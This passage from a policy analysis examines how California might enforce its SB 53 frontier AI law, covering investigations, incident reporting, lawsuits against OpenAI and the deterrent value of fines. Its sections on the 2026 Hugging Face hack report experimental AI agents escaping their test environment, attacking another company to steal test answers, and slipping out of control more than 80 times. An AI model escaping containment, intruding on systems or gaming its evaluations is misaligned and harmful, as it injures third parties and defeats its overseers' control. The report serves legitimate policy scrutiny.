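The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. By December it had announced nothing about the accusation. Outsiders can't tell whether the office read the framework and sided with OpenAI, decided the case was too weak to be the first, or never looked into it.

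### How an investigation would go

The Midas Project found this suspected violation by comparing OpenAI's framework with what the company had published about the model, so the attorney general's office would not have needed an informant to learn of it. SB 53's disclosure duties make this kind of outside checking possible.

The office would next collect evidence. California law lets it subpoena documents and question witnesses before suing, and if a company refuses, a judge can order it to comply. The office would want earlier drafts of the framework, the records of the Safety Advisory Group (the internal panel that agreed the model lacked autonomy), and any messages in which employees discussed whether the safeguards applied. If employees assumed before the release that the safeguards were required, OpenAI's later interpretation would look like an excuse.

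Then the office would have to establish what the framework required. Ordinary litigators can do that, although they would have no court decisions on safety frameworks to guide them. In California contract cases, a judge who cannot otherwise resolve an ambiguity interprets it against the party that wrote the text. Applying the same approach to a framework would help the state, but a framework isn't a contract, and judges are often reluctant to penalise a company for following a reasonable reading of an unclear rule.

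If the judge accepted OpenAI's reading, the case would depend on whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure this and had relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The state would have to find experts to explain what OpenAI's tests had missed, and persuade the judge that those experts were probably right.

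The dispute shows that an attorney general cannot always enforce a company's own promises without settling scientific questions. If a company promises to have two outside teams test a model, anyone can count the teams. But enforcing a promise to add safeguards once a model becomes capable enough requires a scientific judgment about the model's capabilities, and safety frameworks depend mostly on promises of this kind.

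The office would not have to prove that OpenAI knew it was breaking the framework or that the model had harmed anyone. Even so, the case would take a lot of work for a penalty of at most $1 million, unless the court found more than one violation.

Some violations are far easier to spot than others. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* gives the example of failing to publish or update a framework, which a junior lawyer could check for on a company's website.

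### Who gets the information

A false statement is harder to detect than a broken promise. The report from Tallow AI, the invented company that misreported its outside tests, would look exactly like an honest one, so the attorney general would probably learn the truth only from someone who had seen the testers' findings.

SB 53 gives California's attorney general few other ways to find out, because most of the confidential information that developers must disclose goes to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's disaster response.

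| Information | Who receives it | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and reports on models | Everyone | Yes, with redactions |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Cal OES | No |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models | Cal OES | No |
| Employees' reports of dangers or violations | The attorney general, federal authorities or managers at the company | No |

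Developers file the second and third kinds confidentially with a cybersecurity unit, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. An incident report can be very brief. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) says the report must include a "short and plain statement" of what happened, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. An investigator would need much more evidence to build a case.

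Cal OES may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". It must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety and security, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. The attorney general has the same power to share reports, so the drafters presumably expected him to see them. However, they did not require Cal OES to send them to him. The New York and Illinois laws do more to keep their attorneys general informed.

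Enforcement is weakest when a developer fails to report an incident. The attorney general can sue for a civil penalty but may not know that a report is missing, because reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which cannot sue.

Developers might report incidents more candidly if the enforcer did not receive the reports. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which does not license or punish them, because they would be less candid with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). However, the FAA also agrees not to use most of these reports against the pilots who file them. SB 53 contains no such protection, so a developer's lawyers will assume that anything they send to Cal OES could reach the attorney general. California therefore risks keeping its attorney general uninformed without getting more candid reports.

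Journalists and campaigners cannot use the state's public records law to obtain the incident reports and risk summaries, which are exempt. From 2027, Cal OES must publish an anonymised annual report on incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for employees' reports, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). Without these annual reports, it is hard to know whether there are no penalty cases because developers have complied or because nobody noticed their violations.

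### The hack that nobody had to report

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models when its agents escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part, trying to steal the answers to the test, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing.

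At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Yet it looks like the sort of event a frontier safety law should bring to the state's attention. The September 2025 amendments had narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused harm, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators.

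Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has called the gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI agreed that the law needed strengthening and asked the state in August to do so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Bonta's office opened an investigation in September without waiting for an amendment, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. It served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued about seven weeks later, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the hack, which is quick for a case of this size.

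### Why sue under older laws?

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of deliberately removing safeguards from models during testing and of ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading customers and the public about its controls and failing to follow "its own internal policies".

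The last two accusations resemble violations of SB 53, but Bonta had good reasons to rely on older law. Under SB 53, he would have to show that OpenAI's statements concerned catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, whereas the Unfair Competition Law covers misleading business claims on any subject.

The older laws also offer more useful remedies. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). SB 53's penalty section mentions neither remedy. The suit also seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to *California v. OpenAI*, on the compliance website Digital Compliance Bureau. At that rate, 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53, but Bonta seems to care more about the court order than the money.

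His investigation had already drawn out a disclosure that Cal OES's reporting system had not: OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint alleges that the company otherwise answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had engaged constructively with the office and that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

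If the complaint is right about the subpoenas, they were a weak tool against a company with good lawyers. The office could have asked a judge to enforce them, but that takes time. Now that it has sued, it can demand documents and question executives under oath, so the lawsuit is also a way to get evidence.

Bonta has had an advantage with OpenAI that he would lack with most developers, because OpenAI began as a charity and his office oversees charitable assets. The office spent a year and a half investigating the company's plans to restructure and won concessions, including a commitment to prioritise safety, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). His lawyers therefore already knew the company well when its agents hacked others. They would start with much less knowledge of a developer that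 had always been an ordinary business.

### How much enforcement did California pay for?

Before SB 53 passed, the Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated what it would cost each agency. The California Legislature's analysis of the September text gives the figures:

| Agency | Main work under SB 53 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs | Lawsuits; annual report on whistleblowers | Unknown; at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars if it hires staff |
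| Cal OES | Incident reports; risk summaries; annual report | Perhaps the low millions of dollars a year, plus set-up costs |
| Department of Technology | Advice on the law's definitions | Possibly hundreds of thousands of dollars a year |

The committee thus expected California to spend perhaps ten times as much on receiving information as the minimum it might spend on lawsuits over that information. It also treated enforcement as optional, writing that the Department of Justice's costs would depend largely on "whether the Attorney General pursues enforcement actions".

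A few hundred thousand dollars, which was only a minimum estimate, would pay for perhaps two lawyers. The complaint against OpenAI lists eight besides Bonta. They presumably have other cases, but one serious lawsuit against a frontier developer could clearly cost far more than the estimate. Large developers will fund New York's new office, which should be able to pay people to read the developers' filings. New York's attorney general will presumably have to find the money for lawsuits elsewhere.

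Technical experts are scarcer than lawyers. Bonta told Reuters in February that he was building an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). The AI expert and technologists he plans to hire will also work on matters other than catastrophic risk. In January, his office sent Elon Musk's company xAI a cease-and-desist letter over sexualised images of people made by its chatbot Grok, and the office was still investigating a month later.

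SB 53 has no equivalent of the specialist division in early versions of SB 1047, so the attorney general's office has to compete for experts with companies that can pay much more. One contributor to the November 2026 report by Ziosi and others on implementing SB 53 has since joined Cal OES, while two others have joined AI companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led Governor Newsom's working group, has moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has moved to OpenAI. The report urges California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

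The office can hire outside experts once it has a case, as states do in lawsuits over drugs or pollution. But it needs its own specialists earlier, to notice a suspicious paragraph in a 200-page safety report and decide which documents to demand.

### What attorneys general did when there were victims

Attorneys general elsewhere sued OpenAI several times in 2026 without any frontier law at all.

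| State | Date filed | Main allegations |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June | Deceptive practices, negligence, fraud and public nuisance over ChatGPT |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | 14 October | Unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents; improper collection of children's data |
| Texas | October | A chatbot that often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children |

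Florida's complaint is more than 80 pages long, contains ten counts, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants to hold Altman personally liable for what it calls his "reckless and willful conduct". Texas has sued Altman too, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. SB 53's penalty, by contrast, applies only to the company.

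The eight states that sued in October coordinated their work. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that they used the same counsel and that large passages of their complaints were identical, though each state filed in its own courts. Many of the claims resemble those that states had made against Meta, which settled in August. A small office like Montana's can sue one of the world's richest technology companies by sharing the cost of the research and reusing arguments that other lawyers have already tried.

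The facts were also easier to obtain. The suits describe chatbots that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, or helped with suicide and violence. Users and their families can supply the conversations, and whistleblowers had already spoken publicly about OpenAI's safety testing. Consumer protection lawyers deal every year with the central legal question of whether a company called a product safe when it wasn't.

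An attorney general who sues under SB 53 has none of this help. The violation may have no victim to complain about it, and the court in the first case will have to decide what words like "materially" and "catastrophic risk" mean. The office can share the work with few other states, since only New York and Illinois have similar laws, and theirs do not take effect until 2027. Attorneys general often hire private firms and pay them a share of any money recovered. A firm might well take a case involving millions of users and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but probably not one over a single broken promise with a penalty capped at $1 million.

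The two kinds of case overlap. The October complaints also mention the Hugging Face hack, and Bernard and Hendrix note that Iowa's has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Iowa has no frontier law, but it could challenge frontier testing in court because OpenAI had admitted what its agents did. The states still have to prove that OpenAI's claims were misleading or its products harmful, and OpenAI says it has built safety protections for children into ChatGPT.

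### Is a lower standard of proof enough?

Civil penalties arguably suit an office with limited resources because the state need only show that a violation probably happened. If the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex went to a criminal trial, for example, OpenAI's lawyers could point to the framework's unclear wording and the lack of any agreed test for autonomy, and either might be enough for reasonable doubt. In a civil case, the state could still win after losing some of those arguments.

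But the standard of proof matters only once a case reaches court. Before that, someone has to notice the violation, understand it and decide it is worth months of several lawyers' time. An office with few specialists will tend to choose cases in which the company has already admitted the main facts or a victim has come forward, and Bonta's suit had both. The Midas Project's accusation was much closer to what SB 53's drafters had in mind, but the company had not admitted the main facts and no victim had come forward.

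It is too early to conclude that the office will never use the law. Complicated investigations often last years, and eleven months is short compared with the thirteen years Texas took to bring its first case under its biometric privacy law. The speed of the OpenAI suit also suggests that California's attorney general is not too timid to sue a large local employer.

A criminal clause would not have made violations easier to detect. Prosecutors would have needed more of the same evidence, and most county district attorneys have even fewer people who understand AI than the attorney general does. A cheaper improvement would be to require Cal OES to send the attorney general a copy of every incident report and risk summary, and to fund a few technical staff to compare them with the companies' public statements.

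## A $1 million fine against a company earning billions

Even if California's attorney general overcomes these difficulties and wins the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53, a large developer could easily pay the $1 million. Critics therefore dismiss such a fine as a cost of doing business. Whether it deters a company depends less on the company's wealth than on how much it would gain by breaking the law and how likely the state is to catch it.

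### When a fine deters

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, gave economists their usual way of thinking about this. He assumed that people break the law when they expect to do better that way than by spending their time and money on something else. A simple version of his model for a company facing fines is that it has a financial reason to comply only if

p × n × F > G

where p is the chance that the state penalises the company, n is the number of violations the court counts, F is the fine for each one, and G is what the company gains by violating the law.

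Suppose that by lying about its outside tests, the invented company Tallow AI avoided a launch delay that would have cost it $5 million in profit, and that it had a one in five chance of paying a penalty. With a $1 million fine for a single violation, its expected penalty is $200,000, so lying leaves it $4.8 million ahead on average. The expected penalty exceeds the gain only if the court counts more than 25 violations. Even if Tallow were certain to pay, the court would have to count at least six.

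The rule treats a company as indifferent to risk, but few companies are. Becker showed that people who enjoy risk respond more to a higher chance of punishment than to a proportionally larger punishment, while people who dislike risk respond more to the larger punishment. The rule also leaves out managers who obey the law because it is the law.

Detection is expensive in this model because investigators and courts cost money. A fine costs society little beyond the expense of collecting it, since the public receives what the offender pays, while a prison term costs the public money and also hurts the offender. This is an economic reason to prefer fines to prison, provided the fines are large enough. The model also suggests that a state with few investigators should set high fines, but California has a small specialist staff and a low maximum fine. A state can't raise fines without limit, however,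 because judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment seems too harsh.

### The maximums on one scale

OpenAI is a convenient example because journalists have reported its finances in some detail. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, the company had annualised revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November, which works out to roughly $95,000 a minute.

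| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time OpenAI takes to bring in that much |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 10½ minutes |
| New York or Illinois, one later violation | $3 million | 32 minutes |
| RAISE Act as first signed, one later violation | $30 million | 5¼ hours |
| SB 1047, first violation, assuming $1 billion in training costs | $100 million | 17½ hours |
| EU AI Act, 3 per cent of turnover | $1.5 billion | 11 days |

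For a person earning $60,000 a year, the equivalent fine would be $1.20 under SB 53 and $1,800 under EU law.

The EU figure comes from Article 101 of the AI Act, which lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article uses turnover from the previous financial year, so the maximum for a fast-growing company would be lower than the figure in the table. The Commission can impose the fine itself, without suing first, for negligent as well as intentional violations. An American developer that sells in Europe already faces this risk, but only for breaches of European duties.

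Revenue is a rough guide to what a company can pay, but it doesn't show what the company gained from a violation. Annualised revenue is also an informal measure, based partly on OpenAI's projections of customer usage. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion last quarter, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Yet a loss-making company can have plenty of cash, and a source told Forlini that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet.

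The value of a launch is a better clue to what a developer could gain from a violation. Forlini reports that OpenAI's revenue was about 20 per cent below its internal expectations, partly because its latest model, GPT-6.2, had disappointed customers. The shortfall works out at about $12.5 billion a year, or $34 million a day. If the model's poor reception accounted for only a tenth of that, it was still costing OpenAI more than $3 million a day in revenue, though not all of that would have been profit. A developer that skipped a promised safety test to launch a popular model a few days early could therefore gain more than SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation.

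### What companies did after a fine

Fines have changed how companies behave in some industries. In *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied 217 American pulp and paper mills, using monthly water discharge records from 1988 to 1996. They estimated that an additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds over the following year. Other mills reacted almost as strongly as the fined mill, presumably because they had learned that the regulator was serious. The effect more than halved in the second year. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect.

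The size of the fine mattered much less. A fine 10 per cent larger reduced violations by only about 1 per cent more. If AI developers respond to fines as paper mills did, the first SB 53 penalty will matter more than whether the maximum is $1 million or $2 million.

But the mills were much easier to police, because they reported their discharges every month and regulators inspected each of them about once a year. Shimshack and Ward also point out that employees could go to prison for deliberately false reports, which helps explain why the researchers trusted the figures. The frontier laws add no criminal penalty for false reporting to their civil fines.

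Power companies also responded to enforcement. *Environmental Violations in the Power Sector* (Foroughi, Hamisheh Bahar and Ng, 2024) compared American plants that had committed a first environmental violation with nearby plants that had not, between 2001 and 2020. The violators later cut their emissions of carbon dioxide, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, partly by burning cleaner fuel and installing better pollution controls. Their owners' production costs rose by an average of $139 million, but revenue rose by $161 million, partly because electricity prices went up, and profits hardly changed.

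So the violators cut their pollution, and their customers seem to have paid for much of it. The power companies passed on their costs most where they had little competition, so AI developers, which face more of it, would find this harder. The study also can't separate the effect of fines from that of other enforcement, since regulators could also order a plant to fix the problem.

Reviews that cover many kinds of corporate crime are less encouraging. *What Works* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies and found that punishment alone did not significantly deter companies. Regulatory policies such as regular inspections did deter them, though not consistently, and combining several measures worked best. A later review, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2021), found some evidence that fines deter, but only in the short term and only when very high.

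That last finding seems to conflict with the result from the paper mills, where larger fines added little. This may be because regulators could measure a mill's violations every month, whereas the reviews also cover offences that companies hide, such as fraud. A false safety report is more like fraud than like a mill's discharge, so the reviews are probably the better guide to how Tallow would respond. They give little reason to expect a low fine by itself to have much effect.

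### Does it help to punish executives?

The evidence on personal liability is no stronger. NYU's *How to Punish a Corporation* describes Sally Simpson and colleagues' analysis of 116 studies, which found no consistent deterrent effect of punitive sanctions on individuals or companies. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* is a little more favourable to personal liability, concluding that regulators' sanctions seem to work on individuals, while their effects on companies vary widely. It reports inconsistent results for arrest and prison.

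For *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991), John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai interviewed the chief executives of 410 Australian nursing homes and compared their answers with how well the homes met care standards. Executives who thought inspectors were likely to detect violations ran somewhat more compliant homes, but the severity of the punishment they expected made no difference. A nursing home is small enough for inspectors to walk through, so the result may not apply to a company with thousands of employees.

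None of this research tests whether an officer who signs a safety report checks it more carefully if she is personally liable. She probably does, and that was the best argument for SB 1047's perjury clause, but nobody has measured how much difference personal liability makes.

### When a fine becomes a price

A small fine may even encourage the conduct it is meant to prevent. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports an experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres began fining parents 10 shekels, then a little under $3, for each child collected at least ten minutes late. The other four had no fine.

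Late arrivals at the six centres rose for several weeks and settled at almost twice the original rate. They stayed there even after the centres dropped the fine, twelve weeks after introducing it. The other centres saw no such change.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents took the fine as a sign that nothing worse would happen if they were late. Before the fine, a parent who was often late might have feared that the centre would eventually do something drastic, such as expel the child. Another common explanation is that parents stopped feeling guilty because they now seemed to be paying for extra childcare.

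SB 53 could have a similar effect if developers assumed that a $1 million fine was the worst that could happen to them. A manager who had once worried vaguely about the consequences of breaking a safety promise could now simply budget for the fine. That assumption would be wrong, because California can also sue developers under older statutes, as it has done with OpenAI.

The day-care result is limited evidence because the parents were certain to be caught, the offence was mild, and the fine was tiny compared with monthly fees of about $380. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine would presumably have stopped the lateness, and they don't claim that every fine backfires.

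In Asnières-sur-Seine, a suburb of Paris, a fine did reduce lateness. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late collections from the town's 32 children's centres fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, after the council introduced penalties that rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income. The council could also exclude children as a last resort. It had consulted parents beforehand and stressed the trouble lateness caused staff, so the design of the fine may not explain the whole drop.

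Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues put the Haifa situation to people in an online survey for *Is a Fine Still a Price*. Respondents expected to be less late when there was a fine, and the fine didn't make lateness seem more acceptable to them. People may not act as they say they would in a survey, but the result is another reason to doubt that small fines usually backfire. The French scheme is the more useful precedent for AI laws because, unlike SB 53's penalty, its fine rose with the offender's income and was backed by a harsher sanction.

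### What else a lie could cost

Defenders of the state laws can reply that the fine is only part of what a company stands to lose, and that damage to its reputation could cost far more. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2011) examined how share prices moved when British financial regulators announced that they had penalised a company. The loss of reputation cost shareholders almost nine times as much as the fine. The published version (2017) explains that Britain was a good place to measure this because regulators there made only one public announcement in each case.

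If the same ratio held for Tallow, a $1 million penalty would cost it about $10 million in all. With a one in five chance of a penalty, the expected cost would be $2 million, well above $200,000 but still less than the $5 million gain. The ratio might not hold, though, because share prices fell only when a company had wronged its customers or investors. When it had harmed third parties, prices if anything rose slightly. People poisoned by a stranger using Tallow's model are third parties, and in a VoxEU column on the research, Armour, Mayer and Polo concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties for this kind of harm. Tallow's lie might still lower its share price, because customers and investors had also relied on the report.

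Courts could also count several violations. Tallow made its false claim in three documents, which might raise its expected penalty under SB 53 to $600,000. To reach 26 violations, it would have to do something like skip a promised monthly test for more than two years. New York sets a higher maximum for later violations, so if a court there counted ten violations and treated the last nine as "subsequent", the total penalty could reach $28 million, enough to outweigh a $5 million gain at the same odds.

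An injunction could do more than any of these fines if it came early enough. If a judge ordered Tallow to postpone its launch until it had corrected the report, Tallow would no longer have a reason to lie. In its suit against OpenAI, California asks for an injunction and for the company's profits from the alleged practices. Taking away profits helps only a little. Even if a court could make Tallow hand over its $5 million gain on top of the penalty, the court would still have to count more than 20 violations, instead of more than 25, for Tallow to expect to lose money by lying.

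Tort claims could be much larger. The poisoning victims might win many millions of dollars if they proved negligence, and California juries can add punitive damages on clear and convincing evidence of fraud or malice. But these suits deter Tallow from lying only to the extent that it expects someone to get hurt and to prove the connection. They also deter less in the worst cases, because once a disaster has cost more than a company owns, its shareholders have nothing further to lose and little financial reason to prevent a bigger one.

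Business customers can write safety promises into their contracts and switch to a rival if a developer breaks them. That threat is realistic, since Forlini reports that Google's Neon model has been gaining market share. But customers have mostly switched for better or cheaper models, and it is unclear how many would switch over a misleading safety report. Insurers could charge careless developers higher premiums. California law bars insurers from covering losses that a policyholder causes wilfully, so a company that lied might have to pay its victims itself.

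Most of these losses depend on someone discovering the lie. Customers won't leave over a test result they have never seen, and an insurer that trusts a false report will charge too little. Adding these losses to the fine makes the total penalty larger but does little to raise p, the weakest part of the state's case.

The best defence of the $1 million maximum is that most of the law costs little to obey. A company that published its framework a month late might save a few thousand dollars in staff time, and anyone could see that the document was missing. If the chance of a penalty were 90%, even a $20,000 fine would outweigh that saving. The objection that companies will treat fines as a cost of doing business is therefore weak for paperwork, but strong when a company can protect a valuable launch by hiding a bad result or quietly breaking a promise. Those violations are also the most likely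 to cause deaths.

### Larger fines, daily fines and bans

Legislators could strengthen the penalties without sending anyone to prison. The simplest change would be to tie the maximum to revenue, as the EU does. If Tallow had revenue of $3 billion, a maximum of 1 per cent would be $30 million. With a one in five chance of having to pay it, the expected penalty would be $6 million, just enough to outweigh Tallow's gain from lying.

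A fine based on revenue may have little to do with the offence. A company that earned most of its money from advertising could owe billions over a small AI project, while a laboratory with rich investors but few customers would owe almost nothing. Larger fines would also be harder to collect. A company facing a $1.5 billion penalty will spend years on appeals, and the attorney general's office, which would have to fight them, might settle for much less. California's courts also strike down excessive fines, although they consider the defendant's ability to pay, which would favour the state here.

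Daily penalties are already common in California. The state's AI Transparency Act, which covers the labelling of AI-generated content and comes just before SB 53 in the state's code, sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation and counts each day as a separate violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4*. If that rule had applied to Tallow's false report, the total after eight months would have been about $1.2 million, more than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. SB 53's penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, does not count each day separately.

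A daily penalty gives a company a reason to correct a false report quickly, even if nobody has noticed it yet. It also solves part of the counting problem, since courts can agree on how many days have passed. But the total depends partly on how slowly the state works. Two companies that told the same lie could owe very different amounts because an investigator read one report first. A daily penalty would also do little about a brief violation, such as releasing a model three days before the promised tests were complete.

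Legislators could cap the total penalty, but a low cap would bring back the original problem. Public.Law's *Financial Code section 5310* sets out a California penalty of up to $1 million a day for a continuing violation, capped at $5 million in total. Under that cap, Tallow's expected penalty would be $1 million, a fifth of its gain. The section allows a higher penalty if the violator's gain or the loss it caused exceeds the cap, but only up to the amount of that gain or loss.

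A fine equal to the gain deters a calculating company only if the company is sure to pay it. If the chance of paying is one in five, the fine has to be more than five times the gain. To prove the gain, the state would also have to work out how much Tallow would have earned if it had told the truth, and economists for the two sides would give very different answers. A fine based on the loss caused would be easier to calculate after a poisoning, but it would be zero if the lie had not yet hurt anyone.

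California also allows fines on individuals for some corporate offences. In 2025, the year it passed SB 53, the legislature raised the penalties for breaking competition law. The bill allowed fines of up to $1 million on individuals, and larger ones if the violation caused a greater loss, according to Gibson Dunn's *California State Legislature Approves Increased Penalties for Antitrust Violations*. The civil clause, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16755.1*, covers "any person, corporation, or business entity" and lists factors for courts to consider, such as how long the misconduct lasted. Legislators could have written much the same clause for AI developers.

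A $1 million fine would matter a great deal to most chief technology officers, though perhaps not to one who owned a large share of a successful AI company. Companies might also reimburse officers who were fined, unless the law forbade it. To fine individuals, the attorney general would have to prove what each person did and knew, which is part of what makes criminal cases difficult. The fines might also fall on the safety manager who signed the report instead of the executive who pressed for an early launch.

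A ban would avoid the problem of reimbursement. In 2018 Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, settled civil fraud charges with the Securities and Exchange Commission by accepting a $500,000 penalty and a ten-year ban from serving as an officer or director of a public company. The commission had accused her of exaggerating what her company's technology could do, and Tallow did something similar with its safeguards.

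That ban covers only public companies, so a copy of it would miss the frontier developers that are still private, including OpenAI. A state law would need to cover any frontier developer and stop a banned executive from doing the same job under the title of adviser. Recruitment might be a larger problem. Few people know how to run safety testing at a frontier developer, and some of the most careful might refuse a job in which one disputed judgement could end their career. Legislators could reduce that risk by reserving bans for officers who knowingly lied about past events.
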